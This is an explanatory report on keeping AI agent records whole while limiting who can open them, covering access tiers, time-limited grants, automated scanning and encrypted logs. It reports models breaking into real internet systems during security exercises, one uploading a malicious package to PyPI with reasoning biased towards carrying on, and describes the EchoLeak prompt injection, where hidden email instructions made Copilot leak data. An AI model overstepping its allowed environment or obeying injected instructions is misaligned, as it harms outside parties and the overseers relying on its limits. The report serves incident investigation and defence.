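# Restricted access to AI agent records: tiers, seals and emergency opening

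## Why agent records are kept whole and opened rarely

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks through actions on other systems, such as searching a mailbox, running code, filling in a web form or moving money. Its errors therefore have effects outside the conversation, and those effects may come to light weeks after the run that caused them.

The agent record is everything an organisation keeps about such a run: the prompts, the model's reasoning text, its calls to outside tools and their results, its outputs, and metadata such as times and identifiers. The custodian is the organisation that stores the record, usually the developer of the agent or the business that deploys it. Under restricted access, the custodian keeps the whole record but limits who may open it, when, and on whose authority. An opening is any event that makes protected content readable to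 a person.

### An invoice and its record

An invented case shows what such a record can hold. A bookkeeper at a joinery firm tells the firm's agent to pay this week's invoice from Northgate Timber. The agent searches the mailbox for the supplier's name and finds three emails. One has an invoice for £4,180 attached. Another, apparently from the same supplier, announces a new bank account. In the third, a carpenter at the firm asks a colleague to take the Northgate delivery while he is in hospital for an operation. The agent looks up Northgate in the supplier file, which still has the old account number, writes a few lines of reasoning, and calls the payment tool with the new number. The bank confirms the transfer and the agent reports the invoice as paid. The email about the new account was from a fraudster, and five weeks later Northgate rings to ask where its money is.

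Somebody now has to work out what went wrong, and the record of that run contains most of what they need. It also contains the carpenter's operation, the price the firm pays for oak, and the access token the agent used to log in to the firm's bank.

### What each part can explain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on how aviation and other safety-critical industries study accidents to sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors are choices in the agent's training and design, including its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes text between model, user and tools. Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the agent handled the task, though the term does not imply that the agent has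 a human-like mind. The paper then matches each part of the record to the kinds of cause it can help identify, and these matches apply to the invoice run as follows.

| Part of the record | In the invoice run | Causes it helps to identify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | "Pay known suppliers up to £5,000 without asking" | System |
| User prompt | The bookkeeper's request | Contextual |
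| Retrieved data and tool results | Three emails, the supplier file, the bank's confirmation | Contextual |
| Scaffolding logs | The result of an automatic check on the sender's address | System |
| Reasoning text | The lines the model wrote before paying | System, contextual, cognitive |
| Tool calls and outputs | The payment order with the new account number; the closing message | System, contextual, cognitive |
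| Metadata | Date and time, run identifier, model version | System, contextual, cognitive |

The reasoning text is the hardest part of the record to replace. Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors by the function that failed: observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action. The agent may have missed the mismatch between the new account number and the one in the supplier file. It may have noticed the mismatch without connecting it to fraud, recognised the risk and paid anyway, or decided to use the old account but entered the wrong number. Each error needs a different fix, but the payment order looks the same in every case. Only the reasoning text can help tell these errors apart, and it is imperfect evidence because, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the process that produced its action.

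All of this is a proposal. The matching rests on argument, and the one case the paper works through, EchoLeak, relied on public information. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an email with hidden instructions make Copilot give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could establish from the public advisories that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognised that they weren't and complied anyway. They write that investigators would need the detailed logs, the reasoning text, and the documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the patch to settle that question.

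### What to report, keep and hand over

Nobody wants to publish much of the information that explains an incident, so Ezell and colleagues separate what should go into an incident report from what a developer or deployer should only keep. A report would contain a redacted log, or just the parts that expose nobody, along with the exact version of the model and system, harmless settings, and a basic description of the tools. For the invoice run, the report might be about a page long, identifying the agent and the payment tool and describing a transfer to an account that did not match the supplier file.

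The developer or deployer should by default keep the full inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers. They would also keep details of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. Investigators would get these fuller logs on request if an incident merited it, along with training details and a log of changes to the system. For severe incidents, the paper also suggests supervised access to the scaffolding code or the model itself, so that investigators can run the incident again.

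It is less settled how long these records should be kept. The paper proposes a default period that the custodian can extend once an investigation looks likely. It cites Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Thirty days would not have been enough for the joinery firm, whose supplier rang after five weeks. Ezell and colleagues also suggest longer storage, even with no incident reported, for agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account.

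### Seven runs in 481 million

The best evidence for keeping records a long time comes from a developer's search of its own archive. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems on the internet during security exercises. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts (the text of a run, from the first instruction to the last action). The AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed some. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, found the missing set, which included a fourth incident from January.

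Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, a little under 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe.

These figures support both keeping every record and opening very few. People needed to read almost none of the 481 million records. But nobody could have known in January which seven would matter, and a custodian that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the January run about six months before anyone looked for it.

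The incidents also show why records should be kept whole. In July Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet around them was simulated. A closer study changed its view. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Researchers showed the tool results from that run one at a time to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real at about 1% of its actions. The researchers also restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript, with the evidence altered, to see whether it would act differently. They concluded that its reasoning had been biased towards carrying on. They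 could not have run these tests from a summary or a log without the tool results, and the July explanation would have gone uncorrected.

This may not carry over fully to other records. The 481 million transcripts came from Anthropic's own attack tests, evaluations and training environments, so keeping them had little effect on customers' privacy, and Anthropic needed no one's permission to read them. The same can't be assumed of the joinery firm's mailbox. Software also did nearly all of the searching. A software scan counts as an opening only when a person reads what it has flagged, but the software needs readable text, and any method of sealing records must account for that.

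### When stored records leak

Any records a custodian keeps can leak. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found that outsiders could access a storage bucket (an online container for bulk files) belonging to the AI service 302.ai. The bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 logs of AI chats containing personal information. It also held business documents, according to *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026). Nobody confirmed any malicious access, but it may still have happened.

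Most of that material came from conversations. An agent record can do more damage because it may contain credentials that let a reader act. Early in 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz examined Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and talk to each other. Business Today (2026) reported that they needed only a web browser to retrieve the agents' API keys, the codes software uses to identify itself to other services. A database setting that limits what each visitor can see was switched off. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an attacker could have used the exposed credentials to impersonate agents and enter services connected to them, but Moltbook secured the data within hours and there was no evidence of exploitation. The bank token in the invoice run is a similar credential, and anyone who reads that record while the token is valid may be able to make a payment.

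### Deleting, redacting and restricting

One remedy is to store less. AI companies sell this as zero data retention, in which the provider does not routinely store prompts and responses once it has processed a request. This is the right choice for some customers, but, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, it may make a thorough investigation impossible.

The customer also can't easily check that the provider has kept its promise. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) describes a test in which the security company Dragos sent AI services two million prompts, each containing a traceable fake secret. The anoni.net community (2026) explain in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* that the fakes included login keys for an empty cloud account, so any attempt to log in with one showed the researchers which prompt somebody had read. Moore reports that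 three providers were breached, prompts were stolen, and providers had ignored zero-retention settings. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes its customers' requests on to many such providers, reacted within days. It reports in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it dropped three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model), some of them only as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems. A customer of one of the offending providers could have had no record to consult while a stranger held a copy.

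Redaction removes or masks the sensitive passages in a record and keeps the rest, but somebody has to decide in advance which passages will not matter. Any reasonable redaction rule would mask bank account numbers, which are the evidence in the invoice run.

Redaction software also fails. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41182* describes a flaw in the client libraries of LangSmith, a service that developers use to record what their language-model applications do. Developers could turn on a setting to hide outputs, and the redaction code cleaned the input and output fields of each run. But when a model delivered its answer piece by piece, the library also saved each piece in a separate list of events, which the code did not redact. The full text was therefore stored, though developers had good reason to think it was hidden.

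Restricting access leaves the content as it is and puts off the decision about who needs to see it until there is a reason to ask. A custodian that restricts access may also delete records when their retention period ends and redact whatever it sends out in an incident report. Unlike proper deletion, restricting access leaves a complete record that someone can steal, misuse or demand in court.

### Two ways to fail

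Restricted access can therefore fail in two opposite ways. A record may be too easy to open, whether for an intruder, a curious employee with a general-purpose password, or a manager who got permission to investigate a payment and goes on to read about the carpenter's operation. Or nobody may be able to open it when it is needed, because the key is lost, the only person who can approve the request is on holiday, or the custodian does not want to know what it contains. In the invoice case, the firm could then be unable to find out how the fraud worked while the agent keeps paying the same account.

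Most measures that make a leak less likely make it more likely that a record can't be opened when it is needed, and vice versa. Requiring a second signature, for example, keeps out a curious employee, but the second signer may be unreachable. Both failures are also easy to miss, because a leak may leave no trace that the custodian notices, and a lost key does no visible harm until someone asks for the record.

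Three devices are the main means of keeping records whole while restricting access to them. Access tiers divide the record into parts and specify who may open each part, by role and purpose, so that a support engineer can check the time and model version of the invoice run without seeing any emails. A technical seal is encryption that keeps a record unreadable until a stated condition is met and the keyholders release their keys. Break-glass access, named after the pane over a fire alarm, lets someone open a record in an emergency before the normal approval, but doing so sets off an alarm and the person must justify it afterwards.

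## Dividing the record into tiers and assigning roles

To set up access tiers, a custodian lists the fields of the record and rates each one for sensitivity and for value to an investigation. The custodian then groups fields with similar ratings and decides which roles may open each group, for what purpose and for how long. The invoice run, ratings and time limits used here are invented.

### Listing and rating the fields

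The list has to start from what the agent's software handles, which is far more than the user sees. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical open-source agent processes a message. The runtime, the program that runs the agent, first assembles a system prompt from the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools, earlier chat and stored memories such as the user's location. It then adds every model output and tool result to a single message history. The user may see only part of that history, and Pirch and colleagues warn that the rest can contain sensitive data that nobody meant to show.

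A field called "system prompt" may hold personal details as well as standing instructions. Because everything ends up in one list, the custodian should label each item with its type and origin as the agent records it. Otherwise, sorting a year of text later would require reading it.

To rate a field's sensitivity, the custodian can ask who would be hurt if the wrong person read it, and how badly. The rating applies to the field in every run, because the field that holds the bookkeeper's harmless request to pay Northgate today may hold a question about a divorce tomorrow. When Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Nearly half said they had discussed health topics with a chatbot.

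A field's value depends on what an investigator could not find out without it. Only the payment order shows which account the agent paid, and an investigator needs the supplier file to see that the account number was wrong.

The run's start time and model version are easy to place in a tier open to many people, because they reveal little and matter in almost any investigation. Ezell and colleagues list location among the metadata to keep, but it belongs in a higher tier than the model version because anyone who can see where and when a person uses an agent can follow that person's working day.

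The supplier's bank details are sensitive and essential, so the custodian keeps them but restricts access. The carpenter's email about his operation is sensitive and turned out to be useless, but nobody could have known that beforehand. If it had contained hidden instructions, as in the EchoLeak flaw, it would have been the most important item in the record. The custodian should therefore keep it as a separate item, so that a reviewer can open the fraudster's email without opening the carpenter's.

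The custodian keeps everything except the bank token. An investigator may need to know which token the agent used but doesn't need its actual characters. The custodian can instead store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the token that identifies it but can't be used to log in.

Reasoning text is hard to rate because the model may quote anything it has read. It should get the same rating as the most sensitive item the agent saw during the run. Otherwise, an engineer who can't open the emails could still learn about the operation by reading the reasoning.

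### Who may open what

Suppose a software vendor runs the agent for the joinery firm and stores the agent's records. The vendor employs the on-call engineer and the safety reviewer. The customer administrator manages the firm's account, and the affected user is the bookkeeper. A "case" is a numbered investigation that lists the runs it concerns. The last column is for software, which needs its own permissions.

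| Part of the record | On-call engineer | Safety reviewer | Customer administrator | Affected user | Outside investigator | Scanning software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tier 1: times, run identifier, model version, tool names, error codes, token fingerprint | Always | Always | Own firm | Own runs | Runs in the case | Yes |
| Tier 2: standing instructions, scaffolding logs, location | For a fault, 4 hours | Runs in the case, 5 days | Own firm's instructions | No | Runs in the case | Scaffolding logs |
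| Tier 3: user prompt, payment order, closing message | No | Runs in the case, 5 days | Own firm, with a stated reason | Own runs | Runs in the case | Payment order |
| Tier 4: reasoning text | No | Runs in the case, 1 day | Runs in the case | Written explanation | Runs in the case | No |
| Tier 4: emails, supplier file | No | Named items, 1 day | Only what they can open at source | Only what they can open at source | Named items | Supplier file |

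The engineer's job is to get a broken service running, which doesn't require business details such as what the firm pays for oak. If the payment tool has stopped responding, error codes will usually be enough, and the scaffolding logs cover most of the remaining cases.

The safety reviewer needs the content to explain why the agent paid the wrong account. "Named items" means the reviewer asks for particular emails. Software can find the email that contains the account number from the payment order, and the reviewer starts there. If that email doesn't explain the payment, the reviewer can ask for another item, giving a reason.

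People inside the firm could use the record to get around the mailbox's permissions. An administrator who can't open the carpenter's messages in the mail system should not be able to read them in the agent's copy. In the last row, the administrator and the bookkeeper therefore have to consult the source instead of the agent's copy.

Users can also limit how much of the record is opened. Ezell and colleagues note that people who report a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's identifier, which lets the company find the right log. If the bookkeeper supplies a run identifier, the reviewer can open only that run instead of searching the firm's whole history.

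The table has no column for the carpenter or for Northgate. Neither used the agent, and they may not know that the record exists. In Europe, data protection law gives the carpenter a right to ask for his own data, so somebody must be able to search the record for it without reading everything else.

### Roles, purposes and grants that expire

Role-based access control is the basic method of enforcing such a table. It assigns permissions to roles and people to those roles. When an engineer changes jobs, the custodian changes one assignment, which updates the engineer's permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with attribute-based control, which also considers properties of the object, the action and the circumstances. The paper is about what agents may do, but the same models work for people who open an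 agent's record.

Roles alone are too coarse. If every safety reviewer may open tier 3, they may all read every customer's payments. An attribute-based rule can be much narrower, allowing a reviewer to open a record only if their role covers the tier, they work on the case, the run belongs to that case, and the time limit has not passed.

Such a rule is also the closest software can come to enforcing a purpose limit, which allows records to be opened only for certain reasons. Software can check that a case number exists and covers the run, but not whether the reviewer is reading the emails to understand the fraud or because the customer is a neighbour. Small grants of access limit what a curious reviewer can read, and a log of each opening makes it possible to question the reviewer afterwards.

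A just-in-time grant goes further and removes standing access, so nobody can open protected content by default. Someone who needs it files a request that names the runs, the tier and the reason. If the request is approved, the system gives that person access for a set time, then withdraws it. The custodian has to check the grant each time the person opens protected content, because a check made only at login would let them keep opening it in the same session after the grant expires.

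The main benefit of temporary access is that a stolen login can open protected records for much less time. If twenty engineers have permanent access, their logins can open those records for a combined 3,360 hours a week (20 times 168). If the same team needs three four-hour grants a week, the total is 12 hours. This comparison assumes that an intruder with a stolen password can't also get a request approved. Expiry doesn't protect records that someone has already downloaded, so a grant should normally let people view content without exporting it.

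Microsoft has used this method for Azure OpenAI, its service for selling OpenAI's models to businesses. Its privacy documentation in 2025 described how employees reviewed prompts and responses for suspected abuse. They looked up individual items by request number, on secured workstations, after a team manager had approved a just-in-time request for temporary access. For deployments in the European Economic Area, the reviewers were also located there. These rules restricted the reviewers' access, but the manager who approved it also worked for Microsoft.

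### Software as a reader

A rule that opens a record "after an incident" doesn't work if nobody notices the incident. Northgate called after five weeks, but many failures don't prompt a call. Software therefore has to read part of the record before any person has a reason to, and the custodian should give that software a role with its own limits.

For the invoice run, a simple check would compare the account number in the payment order with the one in the supplier file. It would need access to those two items but not to the emails. If the numbers differ, the flag could show a reviewer the run identifier, the time and the words "payment account does not match". The reviewer would then open a case and request the payment order. The flag should not contain the account numbers, because everyone who receives flags would then see part of tiers 3 and 4.

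Flags are sensitive even when nobody can read the conversations behind them. A "self-harm" label attached to a user's name, for example, is health information. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its abuse-monitoring logs may hold the outputs of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) alongside prompts and responses.

The custodian must also decide when the software reads the record. A check that runs before the record is sealed needs no key, but it finds only what someone thought to look for at the time. Anthropic could search its archive months later only because software could still read the transcripts. A single run may also look innocent. One new supplier account is normal, but the same new account in the records of nine customers suggests fraud.

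OpenAI does not keep some customers' prompts. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the safety systems compatible with this policy judge each interaction separately, but some serious risks become visible only across several. OpenAI is previewing a system called Private Safety Processing to look for such patterns. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and that it would send the company only a narrowly defined safety signal. Its usefulness will depend on how much an analyst can do with that signal without seeing the text.

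Restricting access may make abuse harder to detect. Microsoft lets approved customers modify its abuse monitoring so that no Microsoft employee reads their content, but warns that detection may then be less accurate. It notifies the customer of suspected abuse and expects the customer to respond. Sending the flag to someone already allowed to read the content makes sense for the joinery firm, but it works less well when the customer is the one misusing the agent.

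### The objection to machine reading

Scanning is arguably an intrusion even if no person ever sees the text. People who know that software checks their messages may write differently. The result of a scan can also harm someone without a human reader, for example if the vendor automatically suspends an account. And the rules can change quietly, so a scanner that looks for payment fraud this year could look for union organising next year without any employee gaining new access.

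The classic reply came from the American judge Richard Posner, who defended intelligence programmes in 2005 by arguing that a computer is not sentient and so cannot invade privacy, and that its sifting keeps most private data away from human readers. The point about human readers is strong, because in Anthropic's search Claude did reading that people would otherwise have had to do. The point about sentience is weaker, because the harm comes from what an organisation does with the result, and the organisation can act on a flag without anyone reading the data.

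The EU's highest court has accepted the objection without forbidding the scans. Under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit, where software checks every passenger against databases and preset criteria to look for terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's version of these rules. In *Ligue des droits humains* (June 2022), the Court of Justice held that the system seriously interferes with privacy and that the automated assessment of everyone who flies is part of that interference.

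The Court nevertheless allowed the screening on strict conditions. A person must check each match before the authorities act on it. The judges noted that, on average, at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be wrong matches when someone checked. They also ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human review, partly because people might be unable to explain why the software had picked a particular passenger.

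The ruling covers state screening, not a vendor's fraud check, but its conditions are a good model for one. The rules must be fixed, a person must review a flag before any sanction, and the user must get an explanation they can contest. The account-number check easily meets these conditions. A language model used as a scanner is harder to defend because, although it doesn't rewrite its own instructions, its reasons for flagging a run can be as hard to establish as those of a system that does.

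### Access that tightens with age

Old records are less likely to be needed, and the people in them have less reason to expect that anyone will look. The EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive therefore changes the terms of access as records age. Data is kept for five years, but after six months the passenger information unit must mask (hide but not delete) the details that could directly identify a passenger, including names, contact details, payment information and frequent-flyer data.

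To see the full data again, officials must reasonably believe that they need it to answer a specific request about terrorism or serious crime. A judicial authority, or another national authority with the power to check the conditions, must approve the disclosure. If a non-judicial authority approves it, the unit's data protection officer must be told and must review the disclosure afterwards.

*Ligue des droits humains* made these rules much stricter. The Court held that states could keep every passenger's data for the first six months, and after that only the data of passengers for whom objective evidence suggested a risk linked to terrorism or serious crime. It rejected a Belgian rule that let the passenger information unit itself approve unmasking, because the approver must be independent. It also required independent approval for later case-by-case requests within the first six months,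 except in justified urgent cases. The age of the data therefore has less effect on who must approve access than the directive's text suggests, but a greater effect on which passengers' data still exists.

A custodian of agent records should decide how long access lasts by how late failures come to light. The vendor in the invoice case might end the engineer's access to tier 2 after 30 days, leave the reviewer's access unchanged for six months, and then require a further approval for tiers 3 and 4. The reviewer's access would then have outlasted the five-week delay before Northgate's call. Under the same schedule, records of Anthropic's January incident, which staff found in August, would still have been available under the stricter rule.

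Masking works less well for agent records than for passenger bookings. A booking has a box for the passenger's name, but an email in an agent's record can identify someone through a nickname or a description of an injury. Closing a whole tier is more dependable than masking the names inside it.

The Court's limit on retention is the hardest part to reconcile with keeping complete agent records. By analogy, when the first period ended, a custodian would keep only the runs that already looked suspicious and delete the rest. The custodian would have deleted the January run, because nobody had flagged it by then. A company's incident log is not a police database, and the Court was not deciding how long a company may keep such a log. But a custodian that keeps everything for years needs a better justification than the chance that some of it will prove useful.

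### What the companies allow

AI companies' published rules restrict who can read records, for what purpose and how long the records are kept more than they restrict which fields can be read. For ChatGPT and its other consumer services, OpenAI allows a limited number of employees and outside service providers to read user content only to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support or fix a fault, handle legal matters, or improve its models unless the user has opted out. Access is on a need-to-know basis, and the company commits to logging all of it. OpenAI deletes chats within 30 days after users clear them, except those it has already separated from the user's account or must keep for security or legal reasons.

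Investigating abuse and improving a model require different access to conversations. An investigator needs a particular run and may need to know whose it was, while someone who rates the quality of replies needs a large sample and no identities. A single permission that covers both jobs will be too broad for at least one of them.

OpenAI does not train on business customers' content by default. When developers use its models through the API, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or others from harm. Eligible customers can apply to have their content left out of these logs.

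In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and outputs from its most capable models be retained for 30 days for safety purposes, on every platform that offered the models, according to its notice reproduced in TechFeed's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic would log every human access, use the data only for safety, and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Businesses with zero-retention agreements lost that protection for traffic to these models.

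*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company backed away from the rule in September after business customers complained that it made the models hard to use with sensitive information. The change is narrower than the headline suggests. According to Anthropic's help page, the standard policies still apply to commercial customers generally, and eligible ones can use a temporary zero-retention option for their own internal applications. Anthropic scheduled the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, to arrive in phases from autumn 2026. It combines automated monitoring with the option to store the retained data in cloud systems that the customer controls.

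Customers can also divide some of the record themselves. Where Anthropic requires retention, a customer with a zero-retention agreement can turn retention on for one workspace (a separate area within an account) and leave the others unchanged. The joinery firm could then put an agent that reads personal email in a different workspace from one that only compares timber prices.

The customer's own administrator often has the widest access. The Ledger, a newsletter, compared two versions of OpenAI's terms for business workspaces. Under the newer version, administrators can view, export and delete their users' conversations, and they control how long the workspace keeps its data, which the earlier version left to each user. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes custom roles for larger customers, but these set permissions for tools such as apps, shared projects and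 web search. They don't divide access within a record, for example by letting someone see a run's error codes but not its emails.

### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

The hardest test of these policies so far has come from people reading conversations to assess quality, without an incident to investigate. On 14 September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported on leaked documents showing that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors did not see usernames. OpenAI told the reporter that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

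Leaving out usernames gave ChatGPT users limited protection from the contractors who reviewed their conversations. Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026) explains that reviewers could see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where they might live. OpenAI says its filter for personal information can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) adds that the project was separate from the teams that look for threats of harm. The contractors judged tone and whether the reply answered the question, and a tiered record would have let them do most of that without the memory summary.

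Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI the same month. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that the company misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at outside firms review millions of conversations without users' consent. OpenAI responded publicly to the press reports but not to the suit. Constantin writes that when 404 Media, which broke the story, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer, but pointed to a help page after publication.

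OpenAI's current help page lists service providers among the readers and model improvement among the reasons, so much of the dispute may depend on whether a default setting and a help page amount to consent. In Europe, a company would still have to inform users even if it removed their usernames. Constantin cites a September 2025 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that this duty applies when the company collects people's data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them. The joinery firm's vendor would have to tell users about any outside quality reviewers before the first run and give those reviewers their own column in the table.

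## Sealing the record with encryption and dual control

Every rule in a tier table is a system setting that somebody can change. An administrator at the joinery firm's vendor who wants to read the carpenter's email can give himself the safety reviewer's role, open a case, read the message and then remove the role. An intruder who steals the administrator's login can do the same.

### Two days in Anthropic's business software

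In October 2026, AI agents from Cathedral, a security start-up, entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, human resources and IT, not by attacking Claude. They reached information on employees' pay and job offers, as well as meeting transcripts and Slack messages.

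They also reached some customer details. 서 and 최 (2026), in *앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출*, report that the data covered about 100 Korean business accounts and included names, email addresses, account identifiers and spending figures. Anthropic says that Cathedral got in on 8 October and that Anthropic noticed and cut off access on 10 October. 서 and 최's follow-up, *앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고* (2026), reports that Anthropic told the Korean privacy regulator after 21 days and its customers after 28, although the legal deadline for both is normally 72 hours. The regulator opened a formal inquiry on 10 November.

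According to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026), Anthropic says that Cathedral never reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Anthropic has no evidence that anyone else used the same flaws. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's systems. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules by not disclosing all of its testing, and exaggerated what the findings mean for national security, but Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

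So this was not a leak of agent records, and since nobody has named the vendors or the flaws, outsiders can't tell how much more an intruder could have reached the same way. The incident is still a fair picture of the threat. Many companies let their HR or IT system decide which roles an employee holds, so an intruder who can edit that system may be able to promote a stolen account to safety reviewer without touching the archive. The Slack messages matter too, because a reviewer who pastes a passage from an opened record into a chat has put it back among the ordinary business data, which the archive's protections don't cover.

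### A writer that cannot read its own entries

A technical seal keeps the decryption key away from the people and systems that control the permissions. An administrator who changes the permissions on a sealed record gets only unreadable text.

Encryption alone does not achieve this, because the key may be on the same machine as the data. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's actions before they run. The gateway encrypts the messages, tool arguments and tool results that it stores, using a master key that it also holds. This protects the records from the agent, which has no login for the gateway, and from a thief who copies only the database. But Kodathala acknowledges that an attacker with full control of the gateway's machine defeats the design, and its administrator could also read everything.

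For a seal, the log writer (the part of the agent's software that saves the record) must be able to encrypt entries that it can't later decrypt. Public-key encryption makes this possible. It uses a pair of keys: anyone may have the public key and encrypt with it, but only the private key decrypts. The key holder generates the pair and gives the log writer the public key. For each entry, the writer then does the following:

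1. It generates a random key for this entry alone.
2. It encrypts the entry with that key, using a fast conventional cipher.
3. It encrypts the entry key under the key holder's public key, which cryptographers call wrapping.
4. It stores the encrypted entry next to the wrapped key, and erases the unwrapped key and the readable text from its memory.

To open the fraudster's email, the safety reviewer sends the key holder the email's wrapped entry key and proof of approval. The key holder unwraps the entry key with a private key, which it never shares, and returns the entry key to the reviewer. The entry key decrypts only that email, whereas a single key for the whole run would have opened the carpenter's email too.

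The tier label also needs protection. If it is only a tag in the database, an administrator can relabel an email as a scaffolding log and request it under an engineer's permission. The writer should put the label inside the wrapped package so that the key holder sees the true label before releasing anything.

This arrangement has gaps that the custodian must fill in other ways. Anybody with the public key can forge a convincing entry, so the record also needs proof of who wrote it. The size and timing of entries remain visible and can show that an agent read forty emails at three in the morning. Any scan that needs readable text, such as the account-number check, must run before the fourth step. The agent's software may also save its own message history for the next conversation, which leaves a readable copy outside the seal.

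### Keys that change with every entry

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey developed a method that needed less computation in the late 1990s, when public-key operations were a heavy load for small devices. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* presented it in January 1998, and *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) is the journal version. Schneier and Kelsey intended the method for machines such as an electronic wallet, whose owner might want to tamper with it, or a computer that logs network attacks and may be compromised by one.

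Their design has three parties. An untrusted machine writes the log. A trusted machine, kept somewhere safe, communicates with it only occasionally. A verifier, whom they call moderately trusted, may read some entries but must not be able to change any. In the invoice case, these would be the vendor's log writer, the key holder and the safety reviewer.

The untrusted and trusted machines begin by sharing a secret value, A₀. The log writer then uses a hash function, which turns any input into a short code and which nobody can feasibly run backwards. For entry number j, of type Wⱼ, it computes two values:

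- the entry key, Kⱼ = hash("Encryption Key", Wⱼ, Aⱼ)
- the next secret, Aⱼ₊₁ = hash("Increment Hash", Aⱼ)

The logging machine encrypts entry j with a key Kⱼ derived from a secret Aⱼ, then overwrites Aⱼ with its hash, Aⱼ₊₁, and erases Kⱼ. An attacker who captures the machine after entry 500 finds A₅₀₁ in its memory, but would have to reverse the hash to get A₅₀₀, so the first 500 entries stay unreadable. A trusted machine keeps the starting secret, A₀, and can run the hash forwards to rebuild the key to any entry.

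The entry type Wⱼ works as a permission mask. Suppose it records the tier, and a reviewer has clearance for tiers 1 to 3. The reviewer gets a copy of the encrypted log and sends the trusted machine a list of the entries they want and each entry's type. The trusted machine returns keys for the permitted types and an error code for the others. If the reviewer describes a tier 4 email as a tier 2 log, the trusted machine calculates a key from the false type, and that key doesn't decrypt the email.

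The trusted machine needs only A₀ and a few short values from the log to do this, so it can release keys without receiving the emails. The reviewer can't use the keys to forge entries, because the writer authenticates each entry with the secret Aⱼ, which nobody can work out from Kⱼ. The writer also links each entry to the earlier ones by a hash chain. Changes to old entries therefore show up when the trusted machine checks the log.

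Schneier and Kelsey note that an attacker who controls the machine writing the log can make it record anything. Cryptography also can't stop someone from deleting entries; at best, it can reveal the deletion. Kelsey repeated the first point years later in a mailing-list message that Travis H. quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), saying that such logs work only if the machine can be trusted when it writes them.

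Evolving keys also have a weakness that random, wrapped keys lack, because someone who copies A₅₀₁ can calculate the key to every later entry in that log. If they still have access to the stored text a month later, they can read that month's entries too. Starting a new log every day with a new secret would limit the exposure to one day's entries.

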